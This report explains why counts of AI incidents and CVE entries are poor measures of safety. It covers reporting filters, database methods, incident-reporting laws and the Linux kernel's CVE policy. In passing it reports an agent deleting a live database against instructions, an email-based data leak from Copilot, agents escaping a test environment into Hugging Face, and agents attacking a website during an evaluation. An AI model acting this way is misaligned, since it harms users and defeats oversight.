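# Inferring AI system safety from incident and vulnerability records under uneven scrutiny

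## What the records are and what a count contains

AI incident databases are public catalogues of events in which an AI system contributed to harm or nearly did. Vulnerability lists, which are older, describe flaws that an attacker could exploit in software of every kind. Both exist so that people can learn from earlier failures, but readers also use them to compare entry counts between companies or years. Whether such a comparison reveals anything about safety depends on how much people used each system and how hard anyone looked for its failures.

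A record is one entry in a list of incidents or vulnerabilities, not the event or flaw it describes. Most problems with the counts come from confusing the two.

### Three lists

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a US non-profit. Contributors send in news articles, court filings and other documents, and human editors group them into incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, by the database's editors Atherton and McGregor (2026), defines an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. "Implicated" means roughly that the harm would probably not have happened in the same way without the AI. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents by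 mid-2026.

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service groups press articles into events, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where harm could plausibly follow. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM. The incidents alone are six times the AIID's total, although both lists cover incidents worldwide and draw on much the same press.

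Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a voluntary international programme that gives each publicly disclosed software vulnerability its own identifier. According to NIST (2022), the US standards agency, its main purpose is to ensure that two parties can tell they are discussing the same flaw. Authorised organisations, many of them the makers of the affected products, assign the identifiers and publish the entries. Only a small part of the list concerns AI products. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the founders of the AI Incident Database (AIID) modelled it on CVE and aimed to make similar incidents less likely. A catalogue can serve that aim well even if it leaves out most incidents.

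### Who judges safety by the counts

Stanford's AI Index, an annual statistical report, counts the incidents in the AIID by year, and Our World in Data republishes the counts as *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*. The count rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on the evaluation of advanced AI, presents these figures as an acceleration of documented harm and a sign that deployment is outpacing the capacity to assure safety. That may be true, but the paper also holds that the totals severely underestimate the harm, which weakens the inference. If one incident in ten reached the database in 2023, a rise in that share to about 24% by 2025 would turn 149 into 362 with no change in the number of incidents that occurred.

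Other sources use the counts to compare companies. In 2024 Surfshark, which sells privacy software, ranked companies by their AIID entries. Facebook came first with 48, followed by Tesla with 40 and OpenAI with 39. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which reclassifies AIID incidents, attributes 14% of incidents to OpenAI and 10% to Meta, though the developer is unknown for almost half of the reported incidents. Atherton and McGregor advise against presenting counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure, because a company's high count may come from a broad range of products or from the editors' tagging habits.

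*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists estimating risks for insurance policies among the uses of incident information. Insurers need a rate, so the missing factors matter to them directly. Researchers can answer some narrower questions without a rate by checking each incident separately. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three databases into 9,001 incidents and checked 1,901 of them against companies' filings with the US securities regulator. Half of those checked involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed before or after the incident. That share still depends on which incidents reached the databases.

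The equivalent habit in software security is to rank products by their number of CVE entries. The Stack, a technology news site, reported such a ranking for 2025, with the Linux kernel first, Windows 10 second and Android third. It added that a high number can be a sign of a mature programme for finding flaws.

### The three factors

An expected count of harm records is the product of three quantities:

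**expected records = exposure × harm rate × recording probability**

*Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven, conversations held or installations in use. The *harm rate* is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and people who ask which of two systems is safer usually want to know this rate. It describes a system as people use it, so the same chatbot can have a higher rate among distressed teenagers than among accountants. The *recording probability* is the chance that a harmful event is recorded. This happens only if someone notices the harm, connects it with AI and makes it public, and an editor or a classifier accepts the report.

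*Scrutiny* is the effort people put into looking for, recognising and reporting failures. It enters the equation through the recording probability. A reporter assigned to a famous company, a law that compels disclosure and a firm that pays outsiders to find its bugs all raise that probability without making the system more dangerous.

Take two invented systems.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
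| Exposure (uses) | 100 million | 20 million |
| Harm rate (per million uses) | 2 | 5 |
| Harmful events | 200 | 100 |
| Recording probability | 10% | 5% |
| Expected records | 20 | 5 |

A has four times as many records as B, yet B is 2.5 times as harmful per use. A has five times the exposure, 0.4 times the harm rate and twice the recording probability, and 5 × 0.4 × 2 = 4. Only the harm rate measures safety per use, and A's greater exposure and recording probability outweigh its lower harm rate in the count.

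A causes more harm in total, with 200 events against 100. A health ministry that can send only one inspector might reasonably send them to A. But someone choosing which system to use should prefer A, provided the harms are equally serious and their use resembles other people's.

When the expected count is small, the actual count can differ from it by a large percentage through chance alone. If harms occur and reach the list independently of one another, the count follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of 5, about 95% of counts fall between 2 and 10; with an average of 20, between 12 and 29. Real records come in clusters, since one scandal sends reporters looking for others, so the true spread is probably wider.

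The equation also assumes that each harm produces at most one record and that every record reflects a harm. AIM meets neither assumption. It may record an article that appears more than four days after an event as a separate event, and it includes hazards, which are not harms.

### Why a count alone cannot be split

Suppose we know only that System A has 20 records. That count is consistent with the true values of 100 million uses, 2 harms per million uses and a 10% chance that a harm is recorded. It is also consistent with ten times the harm rate and a tenth of the recording probability, or with a tenth of the use and ten times the harm rate. Infinitely many combinations fit, because the count gives only one equation for three unknowns.

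With more records of the same kind, we could estimate the product of the three factors more precisely, but each factor would stay as uncertain as before. If its entries are genuine and distinct, a count gives a lower bound on the true number of harms. With 20 records from 100 million uses, the harm rate is at least 0.2 per million. The rate equals that minimum only if every harm was recorded, and the count sets no maximum short of harm at every use.

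Changes in counts over time raise the same problem. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) lists four possible explanations for a doubling of reported harms in a year: systems fail more often, reporting has improved, detection has improved, or deployment has doubled. Only the first explanation concerns the systems themselves. The second and third concern how harms are recorded, and the fourth concerns exposure.

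The CVE list went through a change of this sort in 2026. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* shows 3,009 new entries in November 2025 and 17,223 in November 2026. November 2025 was a low month, but the November 2026 count was also four times that of October 2025. The steep part of the rise coincided with the announcement, in April 2026, of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find vulnerabilities on its own. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, which used data to the end of April, Gamblin (2026) found that publications were running 46% above forecast. He attributed almost all of the excess to two organisations that had scaled up their output, and rejected the idea that software had suddenly become less secure. Both accounts attribute the early part of the surge to a higher recording probability, as more flaws were found and published, though neither rules out some growth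 in the number of flaws.

Scrutiny probably does not vary at random across products, so its effects may not average out. Because popular systems attract reporters and researchers, the recording probability is likely to rise with exposure, further inflating the higher counts that heavy use already produces. Careful developers search their own products and publish what they find, which can raise the counts for the firms that take safety most seriously.

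### What outside information can supply

Separating the factors takes a fact from somewhere other than the count. Four kinds of fact are available, each with its own method.

A denominator is a measure of exposure, such as the number of uses. Dividing by uses gives 0.2 records per million for System A and 0.25 for System B, so B now correctly looks worse. B's true rate of harm is 2.5 times A's, but its recorded rate is only 1.25 times A's because harms from A are twice as likely to be recorded, and dividing by use doesn't correct for that.

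Disproportionality analysis compares the mix of failures within each system's records, so it needs no exposure denominator. Suppose privacy failures make up 8 of A's 20 records and 1 of B's 5. Their shares are then 40% and 20%. Exposure cancels out of each share, and so does the recording probability if it is the same for every kind of failure in a given system. The overall level of harm also cancels out, so a system twice as harmful in every respect would show the same shares.

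An audit estimates the recording probability directly. Investigators identify a set of harms without using the list, for example from a random sample of uses or a complete register, and check how many of them appear on it. If they find a tenth of A's harms and a twentieth of B's, then A's 20 records imply 200 harmful events and B's 5 records imply 100. Dividing each total by that system's use gives the true rates of 2 and 5 per million.

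Capture-recapture estimates the total number of cases from the overlap between lists. If half of the cases on one list also appear on a second, the second list probably catches about half of all cases, so the total is about twice the length of the second list. This assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a case's chance of being on the other, so the method is poorly suited to two databases compiled from the same newspapers. Like an audit, it gives a number of harms, which must still be divided by a suitable denominator to give a rate.

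### Severity

Every record adds one to a count, however serious the event. Allmendinger and colleagues collected incidents that include a reply in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and the AIID's own examples include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. Atherton and McGregor deliberately set a low threshold, so a court filing with errors can qualify even if someone later corrected them. On 1 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed fake photographs of two South Korean actors on a date as one entry and a breach of Canadian government networks that compromised 125,000 documents as another.

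Scoring each entry by severity helps somewhat. MIT grades AIID incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), so an analyst can compare only the severe ones. The three factors still affect the count, though with different values. Deaths are harder to overlook than insults, so the recording probability is likely higher and more even among severe cases, but there are far fewer of them to count.

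### Incidents, vulnerabilities and safety

An incident is an event that has happened, while a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product whose exploitation would damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The AI Incident Database (AIID) generally files an unexploited vulnerability as an "issue" and does not count it as an incident.

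*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues failures of AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. It includes two cases from 2025. In one, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing. In the other, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, with no documented harm to any customer. Of the registry's 487 records, 285 come from responsible disclosures and research demonstrations, and only 5 of those involved realised harm. The other 202 records cover attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, and 179 of them involved realised harm. The overall share of harmful cases therefore depends mostly on who was publishing. A single website was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system itself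 acted, and none of those 75 involved realised harm.

For vulnerabilities, the first two factors of the equation change. Flaws exist in a product whether or not anyone uses it, so the expected number of records equals the number of flaws present times the chance that someone finds and publishes each one. Use still affects the count indirectly, because widely used software attracts more people who search it for flaws. A vulnerability record also often leads to a repair, so a product with fifty published and corrected flaws may be safer to install than one that nobody has examined.

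Safety concerns the harm a system would do from now on, in the conditions it will meet. Past incidents are evidence of this, but that evidence becomes outdated. Atherton and McGregor caution that a system named in 2022 may be technically quite different from one sold under the same name in 2026. Past incidents also provide little evidence about rare disasters. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe at each use, then after 100 million uses there is about a 90% chance that no catastrophe has occurred, in which case even a perfect database would show none.

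## How an AI failure becomes a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues identify six filters that an incident must pass before it appears in a public database: detection, attribution to AI, recording, disclosure, capture by the database and fit with its scope. The recording probability is the chance of passing all six.

### One video, six filters

In 2025 a Facebook video in Albania appeared to show the emergency physician Skënder Brataj and the journalist Blendi Fevziu promoting a "miracle" cream. The video, reportedly an AI-generated fake, is now Incident 1451 in the AI Incident Database (AIID).

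Someone must first detect the harm. A buyer who uses the cream, sees no improvement and forgets about it hasn't detected any harm. Slow harms are especially likely to go undetected. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, points out that growing dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion rarely produces a separate event that anyone could report.

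The next step is attribution, which requires somebody to recognise that AI played a part. A viewer may see that the advert is a fraud but assume that the scammers edited old footage by hand. Then someone has to make a record, and that record has to survive. It may not if the platform removes the video before anyone saves a copy.

Disclosure means the record reaches someone who reports it, such as a journalist, a litigant or a fact-checker. Many people have reasons to keep quiet. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of governments, which suppress terrorism-related incidents for national security.

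The Albanian video seems to have been delayed at the fifth filter, capture. It entered the database only in spring 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes how the database's editor was then searching Balkan news and fact-checking services for incidents the AIID had missed.

The last filter is whether the case falls within the database's scope. A fake medical endorsement easily fits the AIID's broad definition of alleged harm, but whether other cases qualify depends on the database. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

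### How the filters multiply

Suppose that 70% of failures pass each filter, counting at each stage only the failures that passed the earlier ones. The share that reaches the database is then

**0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12**

If each filter lets through 70% of the failures that reach it, then out of 1,000 failures, 700 remain after detection, 490 after attribution, 343 after recording, 240 after disclosure, 168 after capture and 118 after the check of scope. Together the six filters remove 88% of the failures, although each removes only 30% of those that reach it. The 70% is only an illustration, since Mengesha and colleagues put no values on the six rates.

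Small improvements multiply as well. If every pass rate rises from 70% to 80%, the share that gets through goes from 12% to 26%.

The distortion is worst when the same failures are more likely to pass every filter. If 1,000 conspicuous failures pass each of six filters 90% of the time, and 1,000 obscure ones pass each filter half the time, about 531 conspicuous failures and 16 obscure ones reach the database. Conspicuous failures then make up 97% of the entries, even though the two kinds are equally common in the world.

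This example also shows why multiplying six averages from separate surveys is a poor way to estimate the recording probability. Across all 2,000 failures, the average pass rate at each filter is 70%. Multiplying the six rates gives 12%, but 27% of the failures get through, because those that pass the first filter are mostly the conspicuous kind.

Mengesha and colleagues expect that a chatbot failure in the United States is very likely to enter a database if a shocking reply goes viral and draws a company statement. They contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to pursue it, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

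### Submissions against a news feed

The AIID and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) differ mainly in how they handle the last two filters.

| | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Submissions, mostly news articles | A feed that processes over 150,000 news articles a day |
| Who decides what counts | Human editors | Language models |
| Latest figure | Incident number 1828, mid-November 2026 | About 19,533 incidents and hazards, 1 December 2026 |

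Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions to the AIID, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, or about 40 each. Most of these contributors send in articles about incidents that they happen to read, and some also use keyword alerts. Which incidents the database captures therefore depends heavily on what these volunteers read, and in which languages. The database had collected 6,173 reports by 14 May 2026, several for each incident (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*).

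The incident numbers have been climbing faster. The database added 109 between February and April 2026 and 148 between May and July. The AI Incident Database front page showed number 1828 in mid-November, 210 above the last one in July. (The highest number is a little above the true total.)

AIM uses language models instead of contributors to create its entries. According to the OECD, a small model first discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. Finally, the system compares the new event with the ten most similar existing entries and uses a model to determine whether to merge it with one of them.

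The OECD's description gives two yields for AIM, about 10 entries a day and about 30, and the running totals support the higher one. By the OECD's count, AIM held about 18,935 entries around 10 November 2026 and about 19,533 on 1 December, an increase of about 28 a day. At that pace, AIM adds as many entries in nine or ten weeks as the AIID has gathered in its history. Comparisons over longer periods need some care because AIM switched to its present method in November 2024 and the OECD has been re-annotating the older entries since.

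### What one entry stands for

Coverage of a serious incident often runs for months, through lawsuits, verdicts and anniversaries, so AIM's four-day window can split one incident into several entries.

Separate events are also sometimes merged into one entry. One AIM entry dated 1 December 2026 combines a British test, in which OpenAI models broke into a simulated network, with the real breach of Canadian government networks. The Canadian breach also has its own entry that day. AIM's hazard entries for the same day include a forecast that advanced AI could destroy up to $500 trillion in asset values, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit.

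Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Many were duplicates or composite stories, meaning articles about a general pattern rather than one event. Removing these left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

They nevertheless regard even a database that overcounts as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so much goes unreported. That is surely right for self-harm conversations, since they put the true number in the millions. The assumption is less safe for rare, conspicuous events such as fatal robotaxi crashes, because reporters may cover nearly all of them and repeated entries could push the count above the true number.

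The AIID's human editors produce fewer duplicates, but they sometimes put a very large harm into a single entry. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. The editors could record the scandal as one incident or record each family's experience as a separate incident. Neither choice is wrong, but the resulting counts would be very different.

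### Whose failures get in

Both databases rely on the press, so what they record depends on what the press chooses to cover. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* drew on the AIID, AIM and a third repository, AIAAIC, and found that all three rely on English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting. It also found that every incident involving a child reached them through an adult, such as a journalist or a litigant.

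Editors can push against this bias, but doing so can produce odd counts. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton's August *AI Incident Roundup* explains that reports of fake videos around an election there prompted a deliberate search through older local coverage. The cluster reflects that search rather than a sudden rise in AI harm in Kosovo, and a similar search in another small country might well have produced a similar cluster.

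Press attention also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes two opposing effects on the AIID. Public interest in AI brings in more reports just as usage grows, which creates a spurious link between reports and usage. As AI becomes routine, however, each failure is less newsworthy and so more likely to go unreported. According to the paper, the growing underreporting probably outweighs the extra attention, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

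Reported incidents of different kinds of harm rise and fall separately. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reported that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. The fall might reflect less harm or just reporting fatigue. The OECD's own *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* describes its 14 themes only as gaining or losing media coverage relative to one another.

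### The missing developers

A failure can be attributed to AI and recorded without anyone learning whose AI was responsible. The developer is unknown in almost half of the incidents in MIT's tracker and, according to Booth, in more than a third of incidents since 2023. Atherton told Booth that when a scam circulates on Facebook or Instagram, for example, the reports implicate Meta but omit which tools the scammers used to make it.

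Incident counts are an unreliable basis for ranking companies. Entries about harmful content often name the company that distributed it but not the one whose model generated it. So many entries name no developer that filling in the missing names could change most rankings. Suppose a database holds 100 incidents, of which 14 name one developer, 10 name another and 45 name none. The first developer's true total could be anywhere from 14 to 59, and the second's from 10 to 55.

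Even a well-documented incident can lack a named developer. In incident 1828, AI agents attacked the website of the research organisation Epoch AI in October 2026, during a safety evaluation run by the firm Trajectory Labs. Epoch published an account but left out the names of the models and their developers because it had not independently verified them. This was responsible, but it means the incident is not counted against any developer.

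The tracker also adds some uncertainty, because a language model classifies its 1,600 entries. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* acknowledges that nobody has completed a systematic validation of these classifications and recommends treating trends as indicative.

### What reporting laws add and leave out

A legal duty to report could bypass much of the funnel, because companies would have to report their own failures even if no journalist discovered them. Three AI-specific laws impose such a duty. The table draws on Mengesha and colleagues and on *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026).

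| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Duty to publish the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems; providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Serious incidents", such as serious harm to health or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | None |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | "Critical safety incidents", including catastrophes with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | None |
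| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control | None |

These laws do not cover most AI use. Gomez and colleagues point out that a data breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented distress would fall below both of California's numerical thresholds. EU reports go to different authorities, and nobody is required to combine them. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones. Some sectors have their own rules, such as US crash reporting for automated vehicles.

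In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

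GovAI observes that the public learned of this and similar incidents from independent researchers, AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Its recommendations include compulsory reporting of near misses, coverage of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and rules on what data developers must preserve. The preservation rules would act on the recording filter. Most people who propose better reporting overlook this filter because they assume the evidence still exists.

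If governments published the reports, comparisons between companies could become less fair for a while, because records would be nearly complete for companies subject to the law but would still depend on press coverage for the rest.

### A stress test of ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues asked whether formal criteria would identify the incidents that matter. They designed their own procedure with eight criteria, drawing on AI regulation and on rules from health, finance and other fields, rather than testing the laws directly. They then applied it to ten cases, each of which could be classified as "escalate" (it needs international coordination), "alert" (other countries should have the information) or "discard".

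Five cases escalated, two produced alerts and three were discarded. The procedure worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear AI role, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. It worked less well for harm that builds up from many small events. At the peak, users of xAI's Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image alone might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, below the 4 required for escalation. The case escalated only because one criterion lets assessors group events with a common cause. SB 53 has no such provision, and EU law does not put the idea into practice.

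The paper traces under-detection to four features of existing rules:

- Most triggers require confirmed harm. A developer may see that someone has stolen its model but have no view of what the thief does next.
- Assessors judge incidents one at a time, so a million small harms never add up to a large one.
- Some thresholds are hard to apply. A developer cannot easily tell from its own data whether it has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".
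- The rules expect events with a beginning and an end. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of a mental health emergency such as psychosis or mania, and that condition has no start date for a report to give.

For the last problem, Gomez and colleagues propose a method from banking. Banks expect some fraud every month and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI developer could likewise report when a harm becomes abnormally common, but developers would first have to agree on how to define the harm and then measure it continuously.

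Ten cases are too few to yield a detection rate, and other assessors might have judged some of them differently. The paper also reports that neither the Grok images nor the ChatGPT case reached level 4 in any single category of harm, which is hard to reconcile with escalating both. More seriously, all ten cases were already public. They had passed the early filters, so the exercise could not reveal anything about failures that nobody noticed.

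These exclusions show how much the scope filter matters. Two of the three discarded cases have entries in the AIID: the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to alert police about a user who later carried out a school shooting. The filter excluded the first because it involved a military system, and the second because the AI might have helped detect the danger but did not cause it.

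### What the editors built the databases for

The AIID's stated aim is to learn from experience, like that of similar databases in aviation and computer security. The people who run it do not offer it as a measure of how often AI causes harm. Atherton writes in the August roundup that clusters of entries should not be read as measures of how frequently harms occurred in a country or involved a company. Kumar and colleagues likewise write that none of the counts in their Agent Incident Registry estimates incidence or vendor risk.

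The Kosovo search preserved cases that foreign media had ignored, which made the AIID a worse sample for counting the world's incidents but a better archive for learning from them. A safety engineer can learn from one detailed account of an unfamiliar failure even if nobody knows how common it is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes how an engineer might reconstruct the technical and organisational causes of a single event before looking for patterns across many.

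*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that specialist teams investigate aviation incidents at length before the findings enter the public record. An AIID entry usually rests on news stories, and the editors acknowledge that reports of autonomous vehicle accidents often lack the technical details needed to distinguish one failure from another. The entries may therefore teach less about causes than the aviation records they are modelled on, aside from any limits on what they can reveal about rates.

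Sean McGregor, who founded the AIID, has argued that governments rather than the AIID should collect incident rates. He told Bloomberg Government in *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that without good government safety statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for the harm that the least responsible one causes.

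## How a software flaw becomes a CVE, and why counts differ between AI products

AI incident databases depend mostly on press coverage, while CVE entries depend on the organisations that assign the identifiers. These organisations follow written rules, but the rules leave so much to their judgement that two products with the same number of flaws can have very different CVE counts.

### From a report to an entry

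Suppose a researcher finds that a malicious web page can make an AI coding assistant run commands on its user's computer. To get a CVE identifier, the researcher goes to a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign identifiers within an agreed scope. The CVE Program's current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, give the CNA with the most appropriate scope the first opportunity to assign one. That CNA is often the company that makes the product, so the company usually gets to decide first whether its own product has a vulnerability.

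If a flaw is already public and the maker refuses to assign an identifier or doesn't respond within 72 hours, the case goes to a supervising organisation called a Root. If the Root decides that the flaw is a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign an identifier. If the flaw is still secret, a researcher who disagrees with the maker's refusal has to start a dispute.

The rules recommend disclosing a flaw and giving it an identifier if it could cause significant harm, or if people other than the maker need to act or assess their risk. Disclosing other flaws is optional. A CNA must not assign an identifier to a flaw that nobody plans to disclose, so a company can fix a minor flaw without disclosing it, follow the rules and add nothing to its count.

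Once an identifier is public, the CNA has at most 72 hours to publish the entry. The entry must include a description, at least one affected product, a type of weakness and a public reference. A severity score is optional.

### One flaw or several

A single report can describe several problems. The main test for counting them as separate vulnerabilities is whether developers could fix them independently. For example, an AI agent might fail to check file paths in four places. These count as one vulnerability if a single central check would fix all four, but as four if each place needs its own fix, even though an attacker gains the same access either way.

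A CNA should assign one identifier when it is unsure whether two problems can be fixed independently, but separate identifiers when it is unsure whether two products share the same vulnerable code, so uncertainty can lower or raise the count. CNAs can also merge, split or reject entries after publication, so the count for a past year can change.

Jericho (2026), in *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean*, compared the CVE list with VulnDB, a commercial database that covers every CVE and many flaws without one. In 2025, 48,175 CVEs were published, but VulnDB recorded only 44,146 vulnerabilities for that year. Jericho concludes that at least 4,000 of the CVEs do not represent distinct vulnerabilities. Part of the gap arises because some CVEs published in 2025 concern flaws disclosed earlier, so the 4,000 figure does not count only duplicates.

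Duplicates are still a problem. According to Jericho, some researchers "farm" CVEs by requesting a new identifier for each re-skinned copy of the same hobby program. The rules forbid separate identifiers for products that share the vulnerable code, but Jericho says nobody in the system checks.

A change in who publishes records can also change the total. In June 2021 Patchstack and Wordfence, two firms that specialise in flaws in WordPress plugins, became CNAs. Jericho reports that recorded vulnerabilities rose from 26,235 in 2020 to 32,365 in 2021, then fell by 591 in 2022.

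CVE counts also fall when a big publisher slows down. CVE publications in November 2025 were 25% lower than a year earlier. Gooding's *November CVEs Fell 25% YoY, Driven by Slowdowns at Major CNAs* traces the fall to a few publishers, including Patchstack, which was in the middle of an internal migration. SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026) lists 3,021 entries for that November and 5,495 for December, an 82% rise that is unlikely to reflect a matching rise in software flaws.

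### Severity scores and enrichment

Analysts can avoid counting trivial flaws by counting only severe ones. They usually measure severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, but organisations can score the same flaw very differently. Mondoo's *State of Vulnerabilities 2026* (2026) cites a CVE that the US cybersecurity agency CISA scored at 9.8 and IBM at 4.4. The flaw is critical by CISA's score and medium by IBM's, so whether a ranking by critical flaws includes it depends on whose score the analyst used.

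The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where for years many analysts got their severity scores. The NVD copies entries from the CVE list and "enriches" them by adding these scores and lists of affected products. NIST (2026) reports that CVE submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind.

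On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich everything. Tenable, a security company, lists the three groups that now get priority:

- flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which attackers are known to have used
- flaws in software used within the US federal government
- flaws in "critical software" as a 2021 presidential order defines it.

All other entries still appear in the NVD but are labeled "lowest priority". NIST also no longer routinely adds its own score if the CNA has already supplied one. It moved its backlog of entries from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled".

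Counts of severe flaws taken from the NVD now depend partly on which software the US government uses. An open-source AI tool popular with start-ups but not used by federal agencies might have many serious flaws that the NVD has never scored. A search for high scores would miss those flaws, so the tool would look safer than a well-documented product with fewer flaws.

Severity scores may also matter less in practice than their prominence suggests. In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) studied 6,464 CVEs in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. For each long-term version of the kernel, they measured the time from the change that introduced a flaw to the first fix. Severity had almost no association with that time, but the version's age predicted it reasonably well, and newer versions got fixes sooner.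 The scores may still reflect danger, since kernel developers deliberately treat security flaws much like other bugs and so have little reason to fix them in order of severity.

### How the Linux kernel's count jumped

Linux kernel developers avoided CVEs for years. The kernel documentation page *CVEs* explains that outsiders often assigned identifiers inappropriately, and that the developers eventually decided to take control of the process. On 13 February 2024, the project became its own CVE Numbering Authority (CNA).

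Przymus and colleagues report that the kernel team then issued about ten times as many CVEs as other organisations had previously issued for the kernel. According to the documentation, almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, but the danger is often not evident when developers fix the bug, so the team is "overly cautious" and assigns a CVE to any bug fix it identifies.

Jones (2024), a member of the team, says in *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned* that many people take this wording too literally. For example, a repair to a broken LED driver would not qualify. In the early months, three people reviewed every change to the stable kernel and voted on it. A change with three votes received a CVE, and a change with two went to a second review. Across several releases, 863 of 16,514 changes, or about 5%, received a CVE.

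What the team counts as a vulnerability depends partly on who is on it. Jones lists data corruption among the bugs to look for. *CVEs are alive, but do not panic!*, a set of slides by Kroah-Hartman, who leads the kernel's CVE work, lists it among the things that are not kernel vulnerabilities. The slides do count bugs that only trigger a warning message, because billions of Linux systems are set to reboot when a warning appears. A project whose users don't have that setting could reasonably leave such bugs out.

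Greg Kroah-Hartman (posting as Greg KH, 2024) reported in *CVEs issued by the Linux kernel CNA* that 977 CVEs had been assigned by 2 May 2024, less than three months after the change. Of these, 362 had year numbers before 2023 and came from the team working through an older database, so more than a third of the initial jump was old bugs that had only just received a number.

The slides give an average of 55 new CVEs a week in 2024. LWN's *Kroah-Hartman* (2025) quotes him as saying that the kernel went from issuing no CVEs to being the third-largest issuer in 2024 and the largest in 2025. But Jericho ranks it third in 2025, behind Patchstack and another vulnerability database, VulDB.

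The same developers were fixing the same kinds of bugs before and after February 2024, and the main change was how likely a bug was to be recorded as a CVE. According to the slides, the new policy is a clear improvement because many real flaws previously had no CVE, while now a small number of CVEs describe things that aren't flaws.

heise online's *Linux* reports that the kernel's CVE team had assigned about 3,375 identifiers and withdrawn around 100 after objections, but that many outsiders and some kernel developers considered many of the others unjustified too. The 3% withdrawal rate can't settle the disagreement, because under the kernel's policy only the maintainers of the affected part of the kernel can dispute or modify a CVE. The rate therefore mostly reflects how often the kernel's own developers changed their minds.

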